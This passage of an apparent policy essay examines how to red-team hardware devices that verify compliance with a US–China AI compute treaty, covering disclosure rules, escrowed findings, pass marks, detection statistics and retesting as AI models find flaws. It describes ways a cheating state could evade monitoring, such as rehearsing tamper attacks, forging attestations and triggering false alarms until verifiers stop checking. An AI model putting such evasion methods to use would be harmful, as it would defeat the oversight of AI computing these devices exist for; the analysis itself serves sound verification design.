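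Open crowds are varied and cheap. A news story reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation put the top reward in DARPA's FETT bug bounty at $25,000 per flaw. Even if all ten flaws had earned the maximum, DARPA would have paid $250,000 in rewards, or less than $20 per hour of work. According to CyberScoop's *DARPA invites hackers to break hardware to make it more secure*, Synack's hackers planned to spend part of that work modifying existing exploits to see whether the new processors would block them. However, someone who finds a flaw in a treaty device might sell it to a government for far more than the reward, without the organisers knowing.

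ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme, which has nearly £50 million, is preparing a more open contest for a different kind of target. AI agents will run small businesses in a physical arena while red teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA wants to admit teams from any country and eventually release the results, including transcripts, for anyone to use. Rival states could then study the evidence themselves instead of relying on the organisers' summary. But if a verification device is already in use, publishing a successful attack immediately would let any prover copy it.

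National laboratories can keep specialists and expensive equipment together for decades, and they know how governments have attacked seals and sensors before. Their weakness is that classification rules may allow them to say that they defeated a device but not how, in which case the other side cannot check the claim and the designers do not know what to repair. Some laboratories also design monitoring equipment, as the Los Alamos seal team did, and they should not be the only ones to attack their own designs.

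Intelligence agencies can use methods that the other attackers legally cannot, such as recruiting an employee or interfering with a shipment. They may also know what rival agencies have done, but they have the strongest reason to keep their findings secret.

Teams from the rival states would have good reason to look hard for flaws, since each state would rely on the device to catch the other. Each side also knows its own industry, so a Chinese team might think of attacks that use a Chinese factory and that an American team would miss. Recruiting these teams could take time. After a workshop of about 40 people, Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that mainland China had essentially no community working on AI treaty verification, so China's early teams would probably have to come from its state laboratories and university hardware groups.

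### How the United States decides whether to disclose a flaw

When a US agency discovers a software or hardware flaw, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for use in spying and other operations. The government decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. "Equities" here means the agencies' competing interests.

The agency submits a flaw that is new and not publicly known to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it. The secretariat notifies the other agencies on a review board, including the CIA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and State. The agencies have five working days to respond. If they disagree, their specialists discuss the case and the board decides, by vote if it cannot reach consensus. An agency that objects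 can appeal the decision.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether the maker can repair it. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it normally informs the maker within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

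An agency that keeps a flaw secret for its own use risks others exploiting it too. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, more than five according to press reports. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to spread around the world.

The process has an obvious defect for a treaty device because every member of the board works for the US government. Some members would argue for keeping secret a flaw that let the United States read China's data or falsify US reports, and nobody on the board would represent China. The rules also exclude some misuse of a product's available features, so a method of disguising training as inference might never reach the board.

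The process has a potentially useful exception for agreements with foreign or private partners, which can limit what the government may do with a flaw. A treaty could therefore require disclosure of anything found in a joint trial, leaving the board no decision to make. China would need a similar exemption from its 2021 rules on product vulnerabilities. These require makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days and forbid people to give unpublished ones to foreign organisations other than the maker. Otherwise, a Chinese red team might break the law by reporting its results to an international body.

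### Parallel teams, sealed findings and rewards

Even a binding duty to disclose is hard to enforce, because nobody else knows what a team has found. A self-interested government would disclose a flaw when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that its rival will find and use the same flaw, *L* is the loss it would suffer as a result and *G* is what it would gain by keeping the flaw for itself. A state that intends to comply has little use for a way to cheat, so it should disclose almost everything that could hurt it. A state that intends to cheat may keep even a flaw that its rival has a good chance of finding.

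Having a team from each side attack the same device at the same time raises *p*. It also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. If one team reports *a* flaws, the other reports *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total is about

*N* = (*a* × *b*) ÷ *m*

If the American team reports 12 flaws and the Chinese team reports 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together the teams have found 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

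If the Chinese team withheld half its findings at random, it would report five, three of them shared, and the estimate of total flaws would still be 20. But if it withheld only the four flaws that the Americans had missed, it would report six, all shared. The estimate would fall to 12, and the device would appear to have no undiscovered flaws. The Chinese team should therefore not be able to see the American list before submitting its own.

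Escrow can prevent this. Each team seals its findings by an agreed date, and both sides open them together. The teams don't have to trust anyone to store the reports, which thieves would want to steal. They can exchange hashes of the documents first and the documents themselves later, so that each team can detect any change to the other's list. A team can still leave out its best discovery, and a skilled team may guess which flaws the other side is likely to miss. Both teams are also more likely to miss difficult flaws, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

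Rewards work best on attackers who are free to accept them. A larger payment could persuade a member of the public to report a flaw, or a firm to keep searching for flaws once it has met its contract. It would hardly influence an intelligence agency whose government expects a strategic advantage from keeping the flaw secret.

Each government could still privately ask its own agency whether the device is safe to rely on. An agency that had found a way to cheat could advise against the device without giving a reason, and the government could infer that its rival might find the same method. This protects only the government that asks, so it would have to supplement the joint trial rather than replace it.

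A neutral team could avoid some of these conflicts. On the similar question of who should act as verifier, Baker and colleagues expect a prover to trust a third party more readily, but note that third parties take longer to set up and lack the intelligence capabilities of major states. As a compromise, they propose a national office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. A red team could recruit in the same way. Fist and colleagues recommend that the US–China AI dialogue start discussing whether two-party or third-party auditing would be suitable. The two countries could use the same talks to decide who attacks the devices.

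### Attacking from the owner's position

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out that a cheating prover could secretly test attacks on replicas and use only the attacks that work reliably. According to the paper, this would still be demanding, because the attacker would have to get past every layer of protection each time and make the monitoring equipment produce plausible records.

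Suppose a state wants to alter 100 servers and will accept a 5 per cent chance that inspectors notice any of the alterations. Its method can then fail no more than about once in 1,950 attempts. The state would need about 5,800 rehearsals in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of achieving that rate. If each rehearsal takes a specialist one day, that is roughly 26 person-years of work, or $8 million at $300,000 per person-year, which a state could easily pay. A red team that had time for 30 clean attempts could show only that its failure rate was probably below 10 per cent. Organisers should not dismiss an attack because the team has not yet made it reliable, since a state would have the time to do so.

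Attackers can use rehearsal to defeat sensors as well as seals. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes a sensor that fills an enclosure with radio waves and watches for changes in how they travel. An attacker might copy or simulate the enclosure to learn how the sensor would respond to tampering. The paper proposes an adjustable surface that keeps changing the reflections, so an attacker cannot rely on a copy with fixed ones. Moving fans also disturb the signal, so the red team needs a complete running server to test whether it can hide tampering in that variation.

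At least one team should have several units that it may destroy, because attackers who must return everything in working order will avoid drilling, etching and other methods that a state would use freely. The team should also have weeks alone with a working installation, monitored only by the cameras and inspections that the treaty would provide.

Insider help is harder to reproduce, but the organisers can test its effects by giving the red team what a corrupt employee would supply, such as a technician's credentials, a signing key or a week's warning of an inspection.

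Control of the supply chain matters most when the prover operates the chips and the verifier does not trust the companies that made them, as with security features built into AI chips. Baker and colleagues think the verifier has simpler options for its own equipment. It can buy from suppliers it trusts, or run the same calculation on devices from different suppliers and compare the answers. The prover, however, would worry that the verifier had planted something in that equipment. A trial should let one team alter a part before assembly, once on the prover's behalf and once on the verifier's, then measure whether the other side's checks find the change.

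Those checks may be expensive. Inspectors can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph the circuits, but modern chips can have up to 100 layers. To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies, each to a different layer, which would use up $3 million of H100s for 100 layers. They also warn that an open-source security core might be a decoy, present on the chip but not properly connected to the rest. A red team with access to the design could submit such a chip to test whether inspectors detect the decoy.

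### Open designs and secret details

Baker and colleagues give arguments both for publishing a device's design and for keeping it confidential. If the designers publish the details, outsiders can stress-test the device and both states have a basis for trusting it. But publication may also help a prover find ways to deceive the device, especially if the designers lack the time to make it airtight. They suggest it may be best to have the public vet some details and to keep others confidential, so that a cheat has to worry about unknown checks as well as known ones.

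The argument for openness seems stronger for devices in the prover's building. The owner can take a device apart, so secrecy delays a state by months at most, but it may keep academics and small firms away altogether. A prover also has good reason to refuse equipment with undisclosed functions. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, says that open-source sensor designs could build confidence that a sensor cannot send out more information than the parties intended. Publishing may harm chipmakers less than it appears because, according to reports cited by Baker and colleagues, thieves have already taken much of the leading chips' design information.

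Secrecy is more useful for details that the verifier can change easily, such as the dates of inspections, the records it will sample and the tests it will run on them. Baker and colleagues describe a way to run an undisclosed test on the prover's data inside confidential computing and release only a few bits of the result. The prover would not see the test, and the verifier would learn little beyond the answer. This would fail if the prover could break the protection and read the test, and the 2025 attacks suggest that the prover might be able to.

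The red team should receive the full design but not the changeable secrets. It could then try to work out those secrets from the device's behaviour, as a prover would over several years. If the team succeeds within weeks, the verifier will know to change the secrets more often.

### Outspent 330 to 1

A state that spent $1 billion would outspend a red team with $3 million, roughly what ARIA is paying, by about 330 to 1. If all the money went on specialists at $300,000 a year, the team could afford ten person-years and the state about 3,300.

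The disadvantage depends on how hard the flaws are to find. If finding a flaw takes an average of *H* person-years, and attackers search at random, the chance of finding it with *E* person-years of effort is

1 − *e*<sup>−*E* ÷ *H*</sup>

Full access to documents, source code and test units can reduce *H*. The table shows what would happen if this access made the small team ten times as productive.

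| Average effort to find the flaw without special access | $3 million team | $3 million team with a tenfold head start | $1 billion effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 person-years | 86% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 person-years | 18% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 500 person-years | 2% | 18% | 99.9% |

These figures overestimate the state's capability, because it could not hire 3,300 equally good specialists or stop them from duplicating each other's work. Even so, a small team with good access should find most of the easier flaws but will probably miss the hardest.

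The tenfold head start helps the red team catch up only if the prover doesn't have it too. If the design is public, or the chip's maker works for the prover's government, the state also becomes ten times as productive and the odds return to 330 to 1. Full access still helps the team find more flaws, but it no longer makes up for the smaller budget.

Access saves the most time on software, communication protocols and key handling, where attackers would otherwise spend months learning how the system works. It also lets a team split a long attack into stages, much as special test copies do in certification. One group could be given the signing key and see whether anyone notices its forged reports, while another studies how to extract the key.

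Access to documents does little to reduce the cost of equipment, factory access or thousands of rehearsals. The hypothetical attack on a sealed AI server would cost about $4.5 million, which exceeds the small team's budget. For such attacks, the team can test the critical steps and estimate the cost of the remaining ones.

A larger budget would help before mass production. A $100 million trial would cost less than 0.1 per cent of the $120 billion needed to replace four million H100s, and it would reduce the odds to ten to one. Without any head start, it would have about an even chance of finding the 500-person-year flaw. Recruiting might be harder than raising the money. Spending it all on salaries over two years would require hiring about 170 specialists, 11 times the number of engineers that tomsmilton counted working full-time on verification technology.

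AI can supply some of the missing labour. The AViD account quotes Anthropic as saying that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The prover state can use such models too, so the red team would need access to models at least as capable. The models should save the most time on finding flaws in code, which would leave more of the team's budget for opening enclosures and altering chips.

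## How much survival would count as ready

Even a well-funded red team with full access will finish with some attacks that succeeded, some that failed and some it had no time to complete. A treaty body should decide how it will judge these results before it sees them. It could require that no attack succeeds, that none succeeds below a set cost, that none succeeds without inspectors noticing, or that the makers repair every known flaw and the attackers then test the repairs.

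The choice of rule matters because a device can pass under one rule and fail under another with the same trial result. Suppose a team spends $5 million extracting a device's key and leaves marks on the enclosure that inspectors later find. The device fails if the rule is that no attack may succeed, but passes if the rule requires only that inspectors can detect an attack. If the rule is that a successful attack must cost at least a set amount, the outcome depends on the amount the parties choose.

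### Four possible pass marks

A rule that no attack may succeed is simple, but the result depends mostly on how good the attackers are. Any device will pass if the red team is weak enough, so a government that wants the device approved has a reason to prefer a weak team. A strong team with enough time will probably find an attack that works. The rule makes more sense for damage that nobody can undo, such as the theft of a model's weights.

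A minimum cost resembles the attack-potential score that certification laboratories use, but for a treaty it should cover the whole violation rather than one device. If an attack costs $5 million to devise and $1,000 to repeat on each server, cheating on all 12,500 servers of a 100,000-chip cluster costs $17.5 million, or about 0.6 per cent of the price of the chips at $30,000 each. A minimum cost is also hard to establish, because the red team can report only the cheapest attack it has found, and someone else may find one that costs far less.

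Ansari argues for tamper evidence over absolute tamper-proofing because it is hard to alter thousands of chips one at a time. For companies and other non-state groups, the hardware would only have to make cheating more expensive than compliance. For states, tampering would only have to be detectable, for instance by cutting open sample chips or finding discrepancies in the chip register.

This standard is harder to apply to a flaw planted in the factory, because inspectors may have no clean chip for comparison. It also depends on inspectors noticing the evidence, and those in the 1967 American trial caught only about 4 per cent of the staged evasions.

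Even a rule that makers must repair every known flaw could be disputed, because experts may disagree about what counts as a flaw. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search for flaws in open-source roots of trust, the components that check a machine's start-up software and sign its attestations. Maintainers of one of these projects, Caliptra, then judged the findings without knowing which system had produced them. On the 56 findings that more than one maintainer reviewed, they agreed only about half the time, which was no better than chance. One rejected 15 of the findings and another rejected 32, largely because the second gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own. A treaty would need to define a flaw before the trial, since a maker will prefer whichever definition leaves it less to repair.

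A repair can also fail years later. In 2021 AMD disclosed a flaw in the permanent start-up code of its Milan server processors. AMD could not rewrite that code, but the processors' attestation keys depended on the firmware version, so a customer could refuse to trust a machine running old firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used the old flaw to extract the secret from which those keys are derived, which let them forge attestations for any version. They needed control of the server's software and firmware, which a prover would have, but did not need to attack the hardware physically. AMD replied that its expert saw no need for action because the attack relied on a flaw it had already disclosed. Retesting should therefore include both the original attack and attempts to get around the repair.

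### When cheating stops paying

Naci Cankaya, in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, bases a less demanding standard on the covert adversary, an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery can try as often as it likes, whereas a covert one loses if it fails to stay hidden even once. Cheating is deterred when

*d* × *C* > *G*

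where *d* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the gain from cheating. If being caught costs five times the gain, detection must exceed 20 per cent. A device that missed three cheats out of four would then be good enough.

The calculation is only as reliable as its estimate of the gain. A government that expected a secret AI programme to give it a decisive military advantage might value that gain above any penalty, in which case even certain detection would not deter it. The parties can increase the penalty for being caught, for instance by agreeing that a proven violation releases the other side from its limits. But they should not assume a ratio of five to one merely because it makes the device look adequate.

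A device's average detection rate can be misleading. Suppose a red team tries ten methods of cheating, and the device always catches nine of them but catches the tenth only 10 per cent of the time. Its average detection rate is 91 per cent, but a cheat who has rehearsed on copies of the device will use the tenth method. The relevant rate is therefore 10 per cent, so the device fails with half the required 20 per cent.

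A long violation gives the verifier more chances. If a hidden training run lasts 30 days and the device has an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing it each day, the total chance of detection is

1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup> = 26%

which would be enough. However, a disguise that fools a detector on Monday will probably fool it on Tuesday, so the true figure could be much closer to 1 per cent. The red team should run some disguises for their full length to find out.

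The size of the violation matters too. Cankaya aims for evasion that is either very likely to be caught or too small to be consequential. If an attack hid 100 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would need about eight years to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. That could be acceptable under a limit on training, but it might not be under a ban on running a particular dangerous model, because 100 chips could be plenty to run it. The pass mark should therefore state how much hidden computing is acceptable for each rule in the agreement.

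### What failed attacks can prove

If an attack succeeds with probability *s* each time, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is

(1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If all *n* attempts to defeat a device fail, the highest success rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would give a 5 per cent chance of *n* straight failures. For 30 failed attempts, that rate is 9.5 per cent, or about one in ten. The limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so reducing it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failures.

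The same arithmetic shows how many staged cheats a device must catch, without missing any, to demonstrate a given detection rate:

| Detection rate to demonstrate with 95% confidence | Staged cheats, all caught |
|---|---|
| More than 20% | 2 |
| More than 50% | 5 |
| More than 80% | 14 |
| More than 90% | 29 |
| More than 99% | 299 |
| More than 99.9% | 2,995 |

Testing deterrence against any one method therefore takes few attempts, but thinking of all the methods a state might use is harder. The tenth method in the earlier example would have only a 1 per cent chance of being caught twice in two attempts, so the test would nearly always expose the weakness. Organisers should still stage more than two attempts, because a device that catches 90 per cent of cheats would miss at least one of two about a fifth of the time.

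Real attacks are not independent. A team may try the same idea many times with small changes. If its 30 attempts contain only three different ideas, the result is closer to three failures than to 30, and three failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 63 per cent. Attackers also learn, so the thirty-first attempt may succeed because of the previous 30. Organisers should count different approaches separately from repetitions, though telling them apart takes judgement.

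The earlier estimate of 20 flaws from two teams' lists is probably too low for a similar reason, because both teams tend to miss hard flaws. Suppose a device has 16 easy flaws and 30 hard ones, and each team has a 60 per cent chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 5 per cent chance of finding any given hard one. Each team would find about 11 flaws, with about 6 in common, and the same formula would give a total of 21 instead of the true 46.

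MacDonald and colleagues provide some real data on overlap. They ran their AI system five times on Caliptra's main firmware with the same model and found 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one run and five in two. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species from such counts with the Chao estimator:

*N* = *S* + ((*t* − 1) ÷ *t*) × *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> ÷ (2 × *f*<sub>2</sub>)

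Here *S* is the number of issues found, *t* is the number of runs, and *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of issues that appeared in exactly one run and exactly two. The result is about 45, which suggests that the same system had at least 20 issues left to find. The estimate is rough because MacDonald and colleagues matched issues by their location in the code, which can merge two flaws or split one.

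Having attackers search for known flaws tests them more directly. MacDonald and colleagues listed 34 flaws that Caliptra's maintainers had fixed after two Google models finished training. The system found 17 with one model and ten with the other. With the second model, it also spotted eight more but dismissed them during its own review. If a search misses half the known flaws, a clean result is weak evidence of safety, so organisers should publish the miss rate next to the result.

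### False alarms and plausible excuses

A pass mark also needs a limit on false alarms. Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power monitoring falsely reports AI training. Kimpson's false-alarm figure is a start, but it comes from a single chip.

The limit on false alarms has to be much stricter than it first appears. Suppose a verifier makes 10,000 checks a year with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. It will receive about ten false alarms. If the prover cheats on five of the checks and the device catches 90 per cent of cheats, there will also be 4.5 genuine alarms on average. Less than a third of all alarms will then be genuine, and a government could hardly accuse a rival on that basis.

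The verifier can investigate an alarm before making an accusation. If this follow-up check confirms 90 per cent of genuine alarms and 1 per cent of false ones, the verifier would make about one false accusation every ten years, and overall detection would fall only from 90 to 81 per cent. These figures assume that errors in the two checks are unrelated. If a power cut can make both give false positives, false accusations will be more frequent.

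The investigation also has to establish why a check failed. Cankaya points out that the cause may be cheating, a random memory error or a mistake in the checking software. If a prover can always blame a malfunction, deterrence suffers. If a device catches 90 per cent of cheats but only 20 per cent of those detections lead to proof, the effective rate is 18 per cent, below the 20 per cent needed for deterrence. But if the verifier treats every error as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants tests that identify the usual causes of false alarms, and a procedure agreed in advance for disclosing more information until the parties can tell error from cheating.

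A trial should include several weeks of honest work, with repairs and software updates, and record the cause of each alarm. The red team should also try to provoke false alarms, because a cheating prover could trigger them for months until the verifier stopped investigating, and then start its hidden training.

### Setting a limit on leaks

A device can leak the prover's secrets through its errors. In Cankaya's design, computers from both sides check each result before it leaves the building, and nothing leaves if they disagree. A malicious device could therefore signal one bit (a yes or a no) by deliberately causing a fault. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on a limit for such faults, beyond which they would become suspicious.

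The right limit depends on the smallest secret worth stealing. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so a leak of one bit a day would take billions of years to reveal it. But the same leak would reveal a 256-bit encryption key in less than nine months. If the device caused exactly one fault every day and chose the hour of the fault to encode data, it could send about 4.6 bits per fault and reveal the key in 56 days. Releasing results in batches would remove most of this timing information.

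A red team can test the limit by planting a known key and measuring how much of it the verifier's equipment can send out. A device that exceeds the limit should fail, no matter how well it detects cheating.

### Layers that fail together

A weakness that several devices share limits how much each extra layer can add. Suppose a fraction *c* of attacks defeats every layer through something they have in common, and that each of *k* layers independently misses a fraction *m* of the rest. The total fraction missed is

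*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*<sup>*k*</sup>

If *m* is 10 per cent and the layers have no common weakness, two layers miss 1 per cent of attacks and three miss 0.1 per cent. If 5 per cent of attacks exploit a common weakness, two layers miss 6.0 per cent and three miss 5.1 per cent. Removing the common weakness would then help far more than adding another device.

Cankaya tries to avoid shared weaknesses by having computers from different makers process the same evidence and compare their answers. Different hardware gives less protection if every computer runs the same checking software, because one bug could cause the same error on all of them. The pass mark should therefore apply to the complete system.

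### Why a pass expires

A pass can go out of date because the device changes or because attackers improve. AI has made the second problem more urgent.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST is considering as a standard, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos model, guided by a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and HAWK was not yet in use, so the review process found the weakness in time. But a treaty body that had approved a device based on an estimated cost of attack could find that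 estimate wrong by a similar factor.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been present in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies still moved the replacement of their own cryptography up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

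Verification devices depend on cryptography to sign attestations and to fingerprint network traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the affected algorithms, so a treaty body could not yet tell from the statement whether a given device is at risk. It could still require that every device be able to change algorithms, because one with an outdated algorithm fixed in its circuits might have to be thrown away. The statement also describes good practice as one in which "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", so passing a single trial would not meet that standard.

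AI has found flaws in hardware security too. MacDonald and colleagues' system produced 64 findings across six pieces of firmware and chip design that maintainers confirmed as previously unknown security flaws, although some were probably the same flaw found in different runs. Five of the findings were in the circuit design of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. These results are directly relevant to FlexHEG, a proposed treaty device, because Petrie and colleagues have recommended OpenTitan and Caliptra as possible bases for its guarantee processor. Each search cost about $8 to $180. The agents worked with source code and simulations and never attacked a finished chip.

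Secret chip designs may not stay secret much longer. *ProcReverser* (2026) uses several AI agents to infer a processor's internal behavior from external experiments, and tests the method on processors built to the open RISC-V standard. New physical attacks also keep appearing. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reports one that requires control of the server and access to its memory hardware.

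A pass could lose its value quickly. As an invented example, suppose attackers find serious flaws in an approved device at an average rate of 0.2 a year. The chance that it lasts three years without one is *e*<sup>−0.6</sup>, or 55 per cent. If better AI doubles the rate every year, the chance falls to *e*<sup>−1.4</sup>, or 25 per cent. A five-year certificate might be reasonable in the first case but not in the second.

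### Retesting an approved device

The cheapest retest is to run an automated search for flaws whenever the code changes. Three root-of-trust projects already use MacDonald and colleagues' system this way, and they checked more than 800 proposed changes in four months. A treaty body could also rerun the search on unchanged code whenever a much better AI model comes out. The old attacks should stay in the test set in case a later update reintroduces a repaired flaw.

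Physical tests cost more and destroy devices, so they would have to be less frequent. It seems reasonable to require one after any change to the circuits or enclosure, after a relevant new attack such as DDRop, and otherwise on a fixed date. At least some of the attackers should be new each time. It also helps to use different AI models. When MacDonald and colleagues compared three models on the same firmware, 36 of the 44 issues were each found by only one model.

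Contests could help track progress in attacks between trials. SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026) invited teams to build AI agents that attack chip designs, with a final in July 2026. Its grading criteria included how often an agent succeeds, how little human help it needs and how well it handles different targets. If organisers used the same verification device every year, a rising success rate would be a sign that the device's approval should end early.

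The red team will need models without some of the usual restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards against using their models to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards are sensible for public use, but a red team bound by them would underestimate how well a state with its own models could attack the devices.

Checking the results may take longer than finding them. Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind. According to Anthropic, finding the attack took one week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that an attack that recovers a key is easy to check because anyone can run the code, whereas experts have to check a theoretical improvement. Trial organisers should therefore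 ask for a working demonstration wherever possible, if necessary on a weakened copy of the device.

### When a deployed device is broken

A treaty has to remain workable during the months between finding a flaw and fixing it. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the two companies' models independently found a critical flaw in the firmware that starts many servers. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), Google's system found it in May and Anthropic's in early September. The corrected source code followed on 15 October, one server maker's updates were dated mid-November, and Anthropic expected the full rollout to take months. The flaw had gone unfixed for 18 years, yet a second AI system found it within about four months of the first. A government that keeps a similar flaw secret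 should not expect to be the only one that knows about it for long.

The response should depend on what the flaw allows. If a device leaks secrets, the prover should be able to disconnect it at once. But a prover could invent a leak to escape monitoring. To discourage false claims, the chips should stop work until a replacement device or an inspector is in place. The prover should also have to demonstrate the leak to technical staff from both sides.

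If the flaw lets a prover falsify reports, switching the device off would only help a cheat. The verifier should leave it running, give its reports less weight and rely more on inspections and other devices until the makers have fixed the flaw and the red team has tested the fix. Finding a flaw would not in itself be evidence that anyone had used it.

Because the verifier in Cankaya's design keeps its fingerprints, it can request the original data later and re-examine past work with better software. A cheat then has to defeat tools that do not exist yet. Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of being caught immediately and, if missed, a 15 per cent chance of being caught later. The total chance is 23.5 per cent, which meets the 20 per cent requirement that immediate detection alone did not. But a penalty that comes years later may hurt less, especially if the cheat has already benefited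 from the hidden model. The fingerprints must also remain secure, so if their algorithm starts to look weak, both sides should fingerprint the stored data again with a stronger one.

Recovery is much easier if the devices are replaceable. Cankaya wants equipment that technicians can add to existing AI hardware for at most 10 per cent of that hardware's cost, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a cluster with $3 billion of chips, replacing all the equipment would then cost at most $300 million, and ideally less than $30 million. Simple optical parts would be designed for quick removal, so that an inspector could take one to a laboratory at short notice.

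The parties could keep pre-tested spare devices from a different maker, so that one flaw is less likely to affect both the devices in use and the spares. If no replacement is ready, the agreement could temporarily reduce the permitted computing to a level the remaining checks can verify. This would give each side a reason to pay for spares before it needs them.
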